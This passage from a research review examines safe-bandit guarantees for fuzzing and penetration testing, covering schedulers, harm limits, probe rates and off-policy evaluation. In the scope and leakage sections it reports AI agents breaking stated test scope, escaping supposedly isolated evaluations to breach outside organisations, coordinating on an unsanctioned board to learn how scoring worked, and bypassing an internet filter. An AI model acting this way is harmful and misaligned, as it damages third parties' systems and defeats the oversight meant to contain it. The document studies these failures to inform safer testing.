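| Third | 0 | 0.25 |

The third action is unsafe, but its reward is the hardest to estimate. With α = 0.1, the average safety value must be at least 0.45, so the learner can take the third action in at most a quarter of rounds, even if it takes the second in all the others. If the target policy takes all three equally often, the most accurate design would take the third in 89% of rounds. Its mean squared error over n rounds would be about 0.035/n, compared with about 0.117/n for the best safe design. The difference between these errors shrinks only as 1/n. Without a safety limit, the difference between the error of a learner that has to estimate the variances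 as it goes and that of the most accurate design can shrink much faster, as n^(−3/2).

To exclude such cases, they assume a condition that simplifies to

√n ≥ x/(Cx − α), with Cx > α.

Here x is the share of the baseline's safety value that the worst possible policy would lose, and C is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the variances of the rewards. As published, the condition requires more data when the safety limit is looser, because a larger α raises the right-hand side. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the opposite effect. The three-action example, where x = 1, also satisfies the condition whenever C is above α and n is at least 1/(C − α)², so the condition does not seem to separate easy problems from hard ones in the way they intend.

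The main error bound instead compares SaVeR with a rule that knows the reward variances but also has to fall back on the baseline. SaVeR's excess error over this rule is of order log n/n^(3/2), whereas on-policy evaluation's error falls as 1/n. The comparison leaves out the accuracy that both rules lose to the safety limit. It also uses an upper bound on the other rule's error instead of the error itself, so SaVeR could be further behind than the result suggests.

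The proof covers problems in which only one path leads to each situation. For a tree with 15 situations, four steps and two actions, one of the proof's conditions alone requires about two million steps of data, ignoring constants.

The experiments used much smaller samples. SaVeR had a lower error than SEPEC on a problem with 11 actions and on one with 30 actions based on film ratings. It also did better than a method that runs the target policy whenever the surplus allows, both on a tree with 15 situations and on a small grid that the theory does not cover. SEPEC took the safe action more often than the running limit required, partly because its own limit applies to every round rather than to the running total.

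## How are bandits used in security testing today?

Security testers have far more tests to choose from than time to run them. In *fuzzing*, a program called a fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs to find crashes and vulnerabilities. In a *penetration test*, someone with permission tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Bandit methods are a natural fit for both because they involve repeated choices, and each test shows only its own result.

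Most current fuzzers are *greybox*, meaning they record which parts of the code each input runs. The fuzzer queues any input that reaches new code and later makes small changes to it to produce more inputs. AFL and its successor AFL++ work this way. Researchers have applied bandits to many of the choices in this loop. In *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling*, the arms are the kinds of change a fuzzer can make to an input. *Greybox fuzzing as a contextual bandits problem* (2018) uses a bandit to choose how many new inputs to make from an existing one, with a piece of that input as the context. *ReFuzz* (2025) uses a contextual bandit to fuzz computer processors. Its arms are existing tests, and its context is the share of the processor's coverage points reached so far.

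In fuzzing, the reward is usually new coverage, meaning code that no earlier input has reached. Bugs would be a more direct measure, but *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) points out that they are too rare to learn from. In a penetration test, the actions are steps such as scanning a machine or trying an exploit, the context is what the tester knows about the network, and the reward is a successful break-in. Each step also changes what the tester can do next, so penetration testing is strictly a multi-step reinforcement learning problem, not a bandit problem. The cost in both fields is usually time.

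### How T-Scheduler picks the next input

Luo and colleagues built T-Scheduler into AFL++ to decide which queued input to change next. Its arms are the program's *edges*, the jumps from one block of code to another. For each edge, the fuzzer stores one small, fast input that covers it.

T-Scheduler keeps two numbers, α and β, for each edge, both starting at 1. After every run, it updates these numbers for the edges the input covered. If the input produced new behaviour, such as reaching new code, the reward is 1 and α rises by 1. Otherwise the reward is 0 and β rises by 1.

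To choose an edge, T-Scheduler uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random number θ for each edge from a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a mean of α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as data build up. Choosing the highest θ would favour the same few inputs again and again. T-Scheduler therefore multiplies θ by a second random number, drawn from Beta(α + β, α²), whose mean is

(α + β)/(α² + α + β).

Suppose 1,000 inputs have covered a busy edge and 100 of them produced new behaviour, while 18 inputs have covered a rare edge and one of them produced new behaviour. The mean of θ is about 0.10 for both edges. The mean of the second number is 0.09 for the busy edge and 0.83 for the rare one, so the rare edge scores about nine times as high on average.

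Luo and colleagues cite a proof that the errors of Thompson sampling grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The standard proof assumes that each arm's chance of a reward stays fixed. In fuzzing, code can be new only once, and they acknowledge that the chances change during a campaign. T-Scheduler also departs from the standard method by adding the second random number and updating many arms after each run. The case for T-Scheduler therefore rests on its measured results.

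The evaluation compared three versions of T-Scheduler with 11 other schedulers, using about 35 years of processor time. Every run lasted 72 hours, with ten runs per target. One benchmark of 16 targets measured known bugs, and another of 19 measured coverage. The table shows the strongest schedulers. FAST, MMOPT and COE are hand-written rules that come with AFL++.

| Scheduler | Bugs found, summed over ten runs | Different bugs found | Targets with best or equal-best coverage |
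|---|---|---|---|
| T-Scheduler with correction for rare edges | 477 | 65 | 5 of 19 |
| T-Scheduler without correction | 468 | 62 | 13 of 19 |
| FAST (the default) | 472 | 63 | 5 of 19 |
| MMOPT | 471 | 63 | 6 of 19 |
| COE | 459 | 65 | 16 of 19 |

The corrected version found the most bugs, but it beat the default by only half a bug per run across all 16 targets. It did much worse on coverage, where a hand-written rule came first. Luo and colleagues recommend the corrected version for general use.

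The margins over two other research fuzzers, TortoiseFuzz (238 bugs) and K-Scheduler (176 bugs), were much larger. However, both are based on the older AFL, and K-Scheduler failed to build for four of the 16 targets. On one database program, TortoiseFuzz ran only 58 inputs per second, while T-Scheduler ran more than 450.

Choosing inputs carefully also takes time. In separate 24-hour runs, the corrected version spent 74 minutes on scheduling, while FAST spent 85 seconds. FAST averaged 210 inputs per second and T-Scheduler about 94. Luo and colleagues attribute FAST's high average to two quick targets, and they consider T-Scheduler's overhead harmless because the other seven AFL++ schedulers ran only 59 to 100 inputs per second.

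### Bandits against simpler rules

According to Luo and colleagues, Woo and colleagues (2013) were among the first to treat fuzzing as a bandit problem. They compared 26 scheduling algorithms for fuzzers that get no coverage data. In the same amount of time, one of their new algorithms found about 1.5 times as many unique bugs as the bandit algorithm then used in the CERT Basic Fuzzing Framework.

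Yue, Wang and colleagues (2020) used coverage data to revisit the problem in *EcoFuzz*. They argue that AFL generates too many inputs from seeds that keep running the same common paths. (A seed is an input that the fuzzer changes to make others.) EcoFuzz divides its effort among seeds using a variant of the adversarial bandit, which does not assume fixed chances of reward. It found 12 vulnerabilities in GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, and other software, and another in a network-management component of connected devices. According to Luo and colleagues, this generality adds two settings for the user to tune. They also tested AFL-HIER, another bandit-based scheduler, and found that it had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s scheduler without improving the results.

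In more recent work, *CAROL* (2026) schedules whole fuzzers, and BandFuzz (2025) uses reinforcement learning to coordinate several fuzzers on one target.

Network software is hard to fuzz because its response depends on the messages it has already received. A fuzzer has to bring the software into a particular state, such as "logged in", before it can test what happens there. In *The Bandit's States*, Borcherding, Giraud and colleagues treated these states as the arms of a bandit. They tested this on a five-state open-source implementation of OPC UA, a protocol used in industrial control systems. The bandit received a reward of 10 for a new crash, 1 for new coverage and 0 otherwise.

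One study compared four bandit algorithms for fuzzing in ten runs of 24 hours each. Three assume that the chances of reward stay fixed, and the fourth, an adversarial algorithm, does not. The adversarial algorithm should have suited the problem better, because new code becomes harder to find as fuzzing continues. But the four fuzzers did not differ significantly in coverage, with p-values from 0.20 to 0.88. AFLNet, a fuzzer that chooses states by a hand-written rule, reached significantly more code than any of them.

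AFLNet also had an advantage unrelated to its hand-written rule. It started from a complete recorded exchange of messages, which took it straight to the deeper states, while the bandit fuzzers had to work their way there. So the experiment does not show that the rule is better than a bandit. Borcherding and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan at least 30 runs per fuzzer and more targets. Earlier work they cite found that the method of choosing states made little difference in most cases, so a better method may not help much.

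Watkins (2026), in *Adaptive Mutation Operator Scheduling in Protocol Fuzzing*, added two bandits to AFLNet itself, which makes the comparison cleaner. One chooses whether to change a message's content or the sequence of messages. The other chooses how to change the sequence, using the input's length as context.

AFLNet counts an input as interesting if it reaches a new edge or runs a known edge a new number of times, and the first bandit was rewarded for both. This caused problems because repeating a message often changes the number of runs without reaching any new code. On one target, the bandit changed the sequence in 54% of cases, compared with 19% in the original AFLNet. On another, the telephony server Kamailio, its median coverage was 3% below that of the original. Watkins then rewarded only new edges.

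The final tests covered five targets and six versions of the method, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each combination. On OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, three versions reached significantly more code than AFLNet, the best by 0.641%. On Kamailio, three versions reached significantly less, the worst by 1.864%. There were no significant differences on the other three targets. After a Bonferroni correction for all 30 comparisons, only two differences remain significant, both losses on Kamailio.

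Successes may have been too rare for the bandits to learn much. On DNSmasq, a name server, only 0.0034% of sequence changes led to a new edge. At about five inputs per second, that is one or two successes in a 24-hour run. Most discoveries came in the first few hours, so the bandits' estimates largely reflected conditions that no longer held. Because the fuzzer often applies several changes at once, a useless change can also share the credit for a success.

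### A price on every step of an attack

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Policy Optimization for Effective and Cost-Conscious Penetration Testing*, include a cost explicitly. Every step costs 1, and a successful break-in earns a large reward, given as 100 in one place and 200 in another. One neural network estimates the future reward R of each possible step, and a second estimates its future cost C. The learner takes the step with the highest value of

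R − λC,

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of a unit of cost. It starts at 1. After each attack, the learner adds 0.001 times the difference between that attack's cost and the average cost of past attacks, and it never lets λ fall below zero. An unusually long attack therefore makes further steps more expensive.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three simulated networks. On the hardest, it took an average of 24 steps per attack, compared with 146 for random choice, 204 for a rule-based tester and 322 for a standard learner without the cost term. The gain is mostly in speed, since even random choice produced 1,370 successful paths in 1,372 attacks. The published success rates are much lower, at 4.5% for the new method and 0.7% for random choice. According to the paper, these rates are the number of different paths divided by the number of attacks, but that calculation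 gives 59% and 50%. The published figures match the number of different paths divided by the number of training steps.

The method has no fixed limit on cost. Cai and colleagues describe the general problem with a threshold, but the rule for λ uses the average of past costs instead. If every attack took 500 steps, λ would not change.

A fixed threshold would still not make each action safe. Suppose the cost is the number of times the target crashes, with a limit of 0.05 crashes per attack, and a break-in earns 100. A quick attack succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the target 30% of the time. A slow one succeeds 60% of the time and never crashes it. Their scores are 90 − 0.3λ and 60, so the learner chooses the quick attack until λ reaches 100. Each quick attack raises λ by 0.001 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.00025 on average. If λ starts at 1, it takes about 396,000 attacks to reach 100, and about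 119,000 of them crash the target.

A higher learning rate would shorten this phase, but it would not end the crashes. Once λ passes 100, the learner switches to the slow attack, its crash rate drops below the limit, and λ falls until the quick attack looks better again. The average settles at 0.05 crashes per attack, with about one attack in six still quick. The constraint is cumulative, so it allows these quick attacks even though each has six times the permitted crash rate. Under the stage-wise methods described earlier, the learner would never choose the quick attack on its own, whatever its reward.

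### Who counts the damage?

| System | Reward | Cost | Effect of a crash on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Scheduler | New behaviour | None | No penalty |
| Borcherding and colleagues | New coverage or a new crash | None | A reward of 10 if the crash is new |
| Watkins | A new edge | None | No penalty |
| Cai and colleagues | A successful break-in | 1 per step | No penalty |

None of these four systems penalises harm to the target. Cai and colleagues give a step that brings down a server the same penalty as a harmless scan. Twenty harmless scans therefore receive twenty times the penalty of one destructive exploit, which can favour the more dangerous route.

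In fuzzing, a crash usually counts as a success. This is reasonable when the target is a copy that can be restarted quickly, but not when it is a machine in use. Fuzzers can also reward other kinds of strain on the target. For example, Luo and colleagues' scheduler, MobFuzz, favours inputs that make the program use more memory.

A harm limit would therefore rule out some of the crashes these fuzzers are rewarded for finding. If Borcherding and colleagues' fuzzers had to keep the crash rate at or below one in 1,000 inputs, crashes, at a reward of 10 each, could add at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to the average reward per input, however well the bandit learned. Only new crashes are rewarded, but repeated ones would also count toward the limit.

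None of the four systems has a proven limit on the harm it can cause, either per action or over a whole run. It is unclear whether any security tester does.

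## Do the guarantees for learning hold when live systems are tested?

A safe bandit could in principle give a security tester the proven limit on harm that current tools lack. But a security test must both stay within its *scope*, the systems and operations the tester is authorized to touch, and limit side effects such as outages, delays and changed data. Learning helps only with the side effects, which often become known only when a probe causes them. The client sets the scope before the test begins, so nobody has to discover it by trial.

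Ho notes in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* that planning, authorization and rules of engagement are central to the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the general guide to security testing from NIST, the US standards agency. A learner should not treat such rules as one more cost. If it gives every out-of-scope action a cost of 1 and keeps its mean cost at or below 0.01, it may still leave the scope in one round out of a hundred for as long as it runs. A filter that removes those actions from the learner's list prevents all of them, and it needs no data, confidence sets or slack. A safe bandit is then useful for choosing among authorized actions whose side effects are uncertain.

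### Enforcing the scope

When the scope is a list of addresses, a firewall can enforce it, and human supervision is another option. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could end a run, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent left the scope, but only five agent runs got far enough to report any vulnerabilities. With five clean runs, the true share of runs that leave the scope could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

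Much more evidence exists on agents restrained only by a written instruction. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 30 web-security tasks. Each task requires the agent to recover a secret code, and the only way to reach the code breaks the stated scope. Every model attempted every task three times without a scope, three times with an informal scope statement and three times with a formal one, for a total of 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them with a scope.

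In 227 of the scoped runs, the agent submitted the code, which proves it broke the scope. A language model judged the logs of the remaining runs and flagged another 331. In 46 of these, the agent had obtained the code but never submitted it. Some agents seem to have recognized that they had gone too far and looked for a permitted route, but only after they had taken the forbidden action.

| Model | Tasks solved without a scope | Runs that stayed in scope | Same, corrected for judging errors |
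|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% | 95.6% |

Of the eight models, Sonnet had the lowest adherence and Trinity the highest. The correction is based on an expert's check of 100 runs in which the agent did not hand in the code. The judge had flagged 50 of these runs as violations, but 14 of them had stayed in scope. It had missed no violations in the other 50. Trinity scored high partly because it is a weak agent that rarely got close enough to the boundary to cross it.

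The tasks were designed to give agents no permitted way to make progress. A real test usually offers one, and an agent that can reach its goal legitimately has less reason to break the rules. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat the violation rates, which run from 13% to 66%, as upper bounds. This seems reasonable but not certain, because the tasks resemble a hacking competition, and an agent that notices this might be more or less cautious than it would be with a real client. Formal wording made no consistent difference, so a carefully written scope cannot replace a filter.

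Some scopes are hard to turn into a filter, though. In one of the tasks, the agent may read tickets on a helpdesk site but must not change who owns them. The obvious filter would allow only GET requests, which websites normally use for reading. But this site has an internal page that reassigns a ticket in response to a GET request, and the filter would let that request through. Blocking the page by name works only if someone already knows about it. When a scope forbids an effect rather than an address, the tester has to discover some of the requests that cause that effect.

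### When the test environment leaks

The most thorough way to enforce a scope is to run the whole test in an environment with no way out. In 2026, several environments that were supposed to be closed turned out not to be. Between July 11 and 13, agents in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

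METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

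The incidents bear on what a safe bandit could guarantee, although these agents were not safe bandits. A learner that measured harm only inside the test environment would have recorded no harm while it damaged someone else's systems. In the Hugging Face case, containment began a week after the attack had ended, too late for any algorithm that reacts to reported damage.

The failures were not independent either. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of joining, one or two would have joined on average, not 700. The union bound still limits the chance that at least one agent breaks out, because it does not need independence, but it does not limit how many others follow. The proofs also assume that the learner can take only the actions on its list, so they do not cover a leak, whatever the value of δ.

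A single filter may not be enough for agents that can look for ways around it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet names and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An ordinary fuzzer is much less risky because it cannot plan an escape, but it can still do damage outside the test environment if the program under test has a working connection to a real service.

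### What ordinary probes have broken

Even authorized probes that look harmless can have serious side effects. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases from networks that control physical equipment. Two involved a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address to see which machines reply. During one sweep, a nine-foot robotic arm whose controller was on standby swung 180 degrees. Another, meant only to take an inventory, froze a system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers.

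In a third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a part of the network connected to the control system and locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. The consultants went outside the test's scope and caused an outage with a single mistake.

All three cases come from Duggan (2005), *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, so they are at least two decades old. Nobody recorded how many sweeps had passed without trouble, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from these cases. Duggan explains why such equipment is fragile. Control devices stay in service for a long time, so their processors are often generations behind and their networks are slow. Their software may also contain errors that appear only when a scanner sends it unusual messages.

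Modern office networks are sturdier, but testing can still harm them. Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can slow critical services much as a deliberate attack would. They also note that SQL injection, in which a tester enters database commands into an input field, can change or delete data.

### Probe rate as the best fit

The theory fits best when the tester is choosing how fast to probe. A tester can send ten requests per second or a thousand, and the cost is the delay for other users. Sending nothing adds no delay, so the learner has a safe action from the start. This matches the dose model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, in which the intensity of an action scales both its mean cost and the noise.

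Suppose κ = 50 and full speed, 1,000 probes per second, adds an average of 300 milliseconds to the site's response time at night. The added delay must stay within 200 milliseconds with at least 99% probability. The margin for noise is 50 × √(2 log 100) ≈ 152 milliseconds, so the permitted intensity is 200/(300 + 152) = 0.44, or about 440 probes per second. If full speed adds 800 milliseconds in the busier afternoon, the limit falls to about 210 probes per second.

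These averages are unknown at first. If the only information available is that full speed adds at most 10 seconds on average, the learner can start with about 20 probes per second and speed up as the measurements come in. Testers could use such a rule, and the measurements are quick and require few resources.

Delay rarely grows in proportion to load. In the simplest model of a queue, a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives λ requests per second has an average response time of 1/(1,000 − λ) seconds. If ordinary visitors send 600 requests per second, the probes have the following effect.

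| Probes per second | Average response time | Added delay | Added delay predicted from the first 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 ms | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.3 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 200 | 5 ms | 2.5 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 300 | 10 ms | 7.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| 390 | 100 ms | 97.5 ms | 3.3 ms |
| 400 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 3.3 ms |

With a 10-millisecond limit on added delay, a learner that extrapolates in a straight line would allow 1,200 probes per second, but the true maximum is 320. The dose model permits a curved relation between probe rate and delay, but the user has to know the curve in advance. Here the curve depends on the server's spare capacity, which the tester is trying to find out.

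Response times in the queue also violate the assumption about noise. At 300 probes per second, the mean and standard deviation of the response time are both 10 milliseconds. If response times followed a bell curve, about 0.003% of requests would take longer than 50 milliseconds. In the queue model, 0.67% do, about 200 times as many.

The safe probing speed also changes with traffic. If visitor traffic rises from 600 to 750 requests per second, a speed of 300 probes per second that was safe a minute ago overloads the server. A learner that sees the current traffic before each round can slow down in time if the rounds are short. A wide margin also helps. At 100 probes per second, the same surge raises the response time to only 6.7 milliseconds.

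Sometimes the harm depends on the load but occurs suddenly when the load passes a limit. In 2006, controllers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant stopped responding, two water pumps failed and the operator had to shut down a reactor by hand. This was not a security test, but later tests showed that the controllers crashed under heavy network traffic, according to Stouffer and colleagues. The delay just below such a limit may not predict what happens just above it.

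The model fails completely when a single packet can crash a device. Suppose one message on a list of 20,000 crashes a controller. At 100 messages per second, the tester reaches it within 200 seconds. At one per second, it may take five and a half hours, but the controller still crashes. The learner cannot start with a smaller dose because it cannot send less than one packet.

Choosing at random does not solve this either. If the limit is an average of one crash per 1,000 rounds, the mixing method for stage-wise limits lets the learner send an unknown packet in one round out of 1,000 and do nothing in the others. This keeps the average within the limit whatever the packet does, but a fatal packet still crashes the device the first time the learner sends it.

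### The other assumptions

How well the assumptions hold depends on the target. The table gives a rough judgement for four typical settings.

| Assumption | Isolated fuzzer | Staging copy of a system | Production website | Industrial control network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe action | Yes | Yes | Yes, sending nothing | Passive listening |
| Prompt and truthful cost signals | Mostly, since a crash is visible at once | Mostly | For delay, but not for leaked or altered data | Doubtful, since damage may be physical |
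| Bounded noise | Usually unimportant | Usually unimportant | Not near full capacity | Unknown |
| Similar actions have similar effects | No | No | For load, but not for the content of requests | No |
| Stable conditions | Yes for harm, if each run starts afresh | Until the copy goes out of date | No, traffic varies | Varies with the physical process |
| Fixed list of actions | Often | No | No | Possible, if the tester agrees it beforehand |
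| Harm can be averaged or repaired | Yes | Yes | Delay can, leaked data cannot | Often not |

The theory's assumptions hold best in settings where safety matters least, such as an isolated fuzzer. A crash there only requires a restart, so a limit on harm would mostly hinder testing. Such a limit would be valuable on a control network, but few of the assumptions can be relied on there.

Industrial networks have unusually good safe actions. Duggan recommends passive substitutes for the standard steps of a penetration test. Instead of running a ping sweep, a tester can read the tables stored in switches and routers, follow the cables or listen to existing traffic. Instead of scanning a machine from outside, the tester can list its open ports on the machine itself. These methods gather most of the same information without sending anything to a working controller, but they don't show how a controller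 reacts to a probe. The theory needs an intermediate step, either a mixture or a smaller version of the unknown action, and there is none between listening and sending the first packet.

#### False and late signals

A penetration tester often learns what happened from the target's replies, and a defender may falsify these to mislead attackers. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents cope with such false replies. A relay sat between the agent and a deliberately insecure web shop. The shop carried out every request as usual, but in half the runs the relay altered certain replies before the agent saw them. Five language models each did 15 pairs of runs for each of three vulnerabilities, 450 runs in all. A finding counted only if the agent reported the vulnerability and had real evidence for it.

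| What the false reply did | How often | Confirmed findings with true replies | With false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a successful SQL injection look like a failure | Every matching reply | 44.0% | 0% |
| Made another customer's basket look like the tester's own, and empty | The first two times | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Removed password data from a login token | Once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The agents kept trying on SQL injection. The typical run contained 14 more actions than its paired run, and nine of these were repeats. In 19 of the 75 runs, the agent tried a different approach, but none recovered the proof, although the relay had left a route open. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of runs did not help. The agents did much better in the other two cases, perhaps because the relay soon went back to true replies.

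Chen and colleagues falsified evidence of success rather than harm, so their experiment does not directly test a cost limit. The same danger still applies to such limits. Each injection took effect on the server even though the reply reported a failure. If the injected command had deleted a record, a learner that relied on replies would have counted no damage and tried again. A learner can allow for a limited amount of falsification, but here every relevant reply was false, so the amount grew with every attempt.

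The tester therefore needs to measure harm without relying on the target's replies. Ho built such a measure for two simulated systems, a business website and a water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, an automatic checker tested whether the system still worked for a normal user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Four language models each had 30 minutes on each system. At the plant, Claude Haiku found eight of the ten known weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks. The other three models found one or two weaknesses each, and the plant passed every check.

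This pilot ran each model only once on each system, so it cannot rank the models, but it shows that a tester can record harm separately from success. On the website, GPT-5.1 Mini caused no downtime but retrieved personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats, so a learner that measured harm only by downtime would have treated that run as harmless.

A check every 20 seconds catches only about a quarter of outages that last five seconds. At 100 probes per second, 2,000 probes go out between checks, so when a check fails, the learner cannot determine which of them caused the failure.

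#### Small differences and new actions

Safe exploration depends on inferring the safety of one action from similar ones, but in software, similar inputs often have very different effects. Suppose a device sets aside 256 bytes for a message. Messages up to that length are harmless, and one of 257 bytes crashes the device. If harm is scored 0 for a harmless message and 1 for a crash, it jumps from 0 to 1 within a single byte, so a valid Lipschitz constant must be at least 1 per byte. If the harm threshold is 0.01 and 200 bytes is known to be harmless, the learner can certify only lengths within 0.01 bytes of 200, so it never tries 201. With a constant small enough to allow 201 bytes, it would keep trying longer messages and crash the device without warning.

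Many vulnerabilities are jumps of this kind, where an unusual input breaks a program but nearby inputs do not. The smoothness assumption therefore tends to fail at the inputs testers are looking for.

The list of actions also grows during a test. In the helpdesk task of Caldwell and colleagues, the agent found a documentation page that revealed several internal functions, and each became a new possible action. Allowing the k-th action an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)) keeps the total error probability at or below δ, however many actions are added. For δ = 0.05, the margin of error for the thousandth action is then about 2.4 times as wide as it would be for a single action.

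Actions that change the system are harder to deal with. Repeated login attempts, for example, can make a service unavailable to its ordinary users. The test then no longer consists of separate rounds, and a limit on the harm from each action can miss harm that builds up over several steps.

#### Harm that nobody can average out

A few extra milliseconds of delay can be averaged over a month, but when a test could destroy wafers, leak records or injure someone with a robotic arm, the client cares about the chance that such harm happens at all. By the union bound, that chance stays below 1% over 10,000 probes if each probe's risk is below one in a million. Showing by trial that a probe is that safe, with 95% confidence, would take about three million attempts without an accident.

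Nobody could run those trials on a working plant. They might be possible on a duplicate, where an accident would do little harm, but the result applies to the plant only if the duplicate reacts in the same way. The damage-detection methods described earlier don't help either, because they work only after an accident has happened.

### Precautions that do carry over

Some ideas behind safe bandits remain useful when the theorems don't apply. The simplest is a fixed limit on load, set well below the point where delays start to climb. In the queue example, a million requests take 2.8 hours at a cautious 100 per second and 52 minutes at the true limit of 320. A safe bandit could save some of that time by adjusting the request rate to current traffic, with the fixed limit as a backstop in case its model is wrong.

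A staged rollout can limit harm that slower probing would not reduce. Suppose a network has 1,000 similar devices and a certain probe crashes 10% of them. Scanning the whole network would crash about 100. If the tester instead probes one device, then 10, then 100, then the rest, and stops after any stage with a crash, the average number of crashes is about four. This works even when a single packet can crash a device, and it needs no assumption about similar packets. However, the devices must be similar enough for the early stages to be informative, and the tester must wait after each stage for as long as damage might take to appear.

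Averaging is more reasonable when actions can be reversed. If a website's operator promises 99.9% availability, the site can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When staff can restore the service within two minutes, that allowance covers 21 crashes. A running budget like that of conservative bandits then makes sense, because each crash uses at most two minutes of the allowance. The budget would not cover a probe that also deletes data that has no backup.

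Official advice for industrial systems relies very little on learning from live probes. Stouffer and colleagues suggest tabletop exercises, simulations, and scans of a replica of the system. They recommend scheduling any active scans of the real network during planned outages whenever possible, and note that production may have to stop first. Duggan adds that operators must know when a test is running and, if the equipment allows manual control, have someone present who can take over.

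## Can past security tests certify a new way of testing?

Security teams often keep records of earlier tests, but these rarely meet the conditions for off-policy evaluation, which websites use to estimate how a new policy would perform by reweighting logged outcomes. Where the conditions hold, a team could estimate how much damage a new scanner, fuzzer or AI agent would do, and whether it would find more vulnerabilities than the current one, without running it and risking a crash.

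### What test logs leave out

Computing importance weights requires the probability with which the old policy chose each action. Human testers choose by judgement, and their logs record the commands they ran but not how likely they were to choose them. An analyst could estimate these probabilities from how often testers used each action, but testers also react to things they never write down. Suppose half of all machines are fragile, and an aggressive probe crashes 40% of those and none of the others. If testers recognize the fragile machines and spare them, the log will contain no outages, however long it gets. An automated scanner that sent the probe to every machine would crash 20% of them.

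With a scripted scanner, the analyst knows the probability of each action, but every probability is 0 or 1, so there is no overlap with a policy that does anything else. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the inverse-probability estimate is then off by the expected reward on the missing actions. If the script never ran an exploit that a new policy uses in 30% of tests, and the exploit causes an outage one time in ten, the estimated harm is too low by 0.03 outages per test. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such logs can drastically mislead a learner searching for the best policy. A learner that minimized estimated harm would favour the exploit, because an action that was never tried adds nothing to the estimate.

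Off-policy evaluation does not always require randomness. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022) extend it to data logged by some deterministic policies, including UCB, and prove that their estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. A cut-off, for example, can provide a natural comparison if a scanner runs a deep check only on machines with a risk score above 50, because machines that score 49 and 51 are much alike but receive different treatment. A script that treats every machine the same way provides no such comparison.

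A test can also change the system, so later records describe a different system from earlier ones. Failed logins lock accounts, a crashed service may restart in a different state, and the owner repairs what the tester reports.

Yield is also complicated to estimate because a vulnerability can be discovered only once. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance per test of hitting a single bug, while another has a 0.1% chance per test of hitting each of 50 bugs, with at most one hit per test. Both hit a bug in 5% of tests, so off-policy evaluation with a reward of 1 per hit gives them the same value. In 1,000 tests, the first policy finds one bug and the second finds about 32.

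It is also unclear how much each discovery reduces the number of vulnerabilities left to find. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, calls it an open question whether finding vulnerabilities eventually depletes them. It cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) each year. This low rate suggests a large supply of vulnerabilities, but it may not apply to routine scans, which mostly look for the same known flaws.

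Past data are more useful when the outcome does not depend on the tester's choice. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses records from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, to decide which days a project needs extra fuzzing. The data cover 15 projects, 15,210 project-days and 968 vulnerability reports. In a simulation of five strategies for allocating the extra sessions, the one that needed the fewest sessions per vulnerability, about 92, used a simple regression. A code change introduces a vulnerability whether or not anyone fuzzes it that day, so the same records can be used to compare all five strategies. However, the records contain only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually reported, so the simulation cannot count any others that a strategy would have found.

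### When the log contains no outages

Suppose a log of 1,000 tests contains no outages, and testers used an aggressive probe in 1% of them. If a new policy would use that probe in every test, only about ten of the records provide evidence about the policy's safety.

If the probe causes an outage with probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

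p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n.

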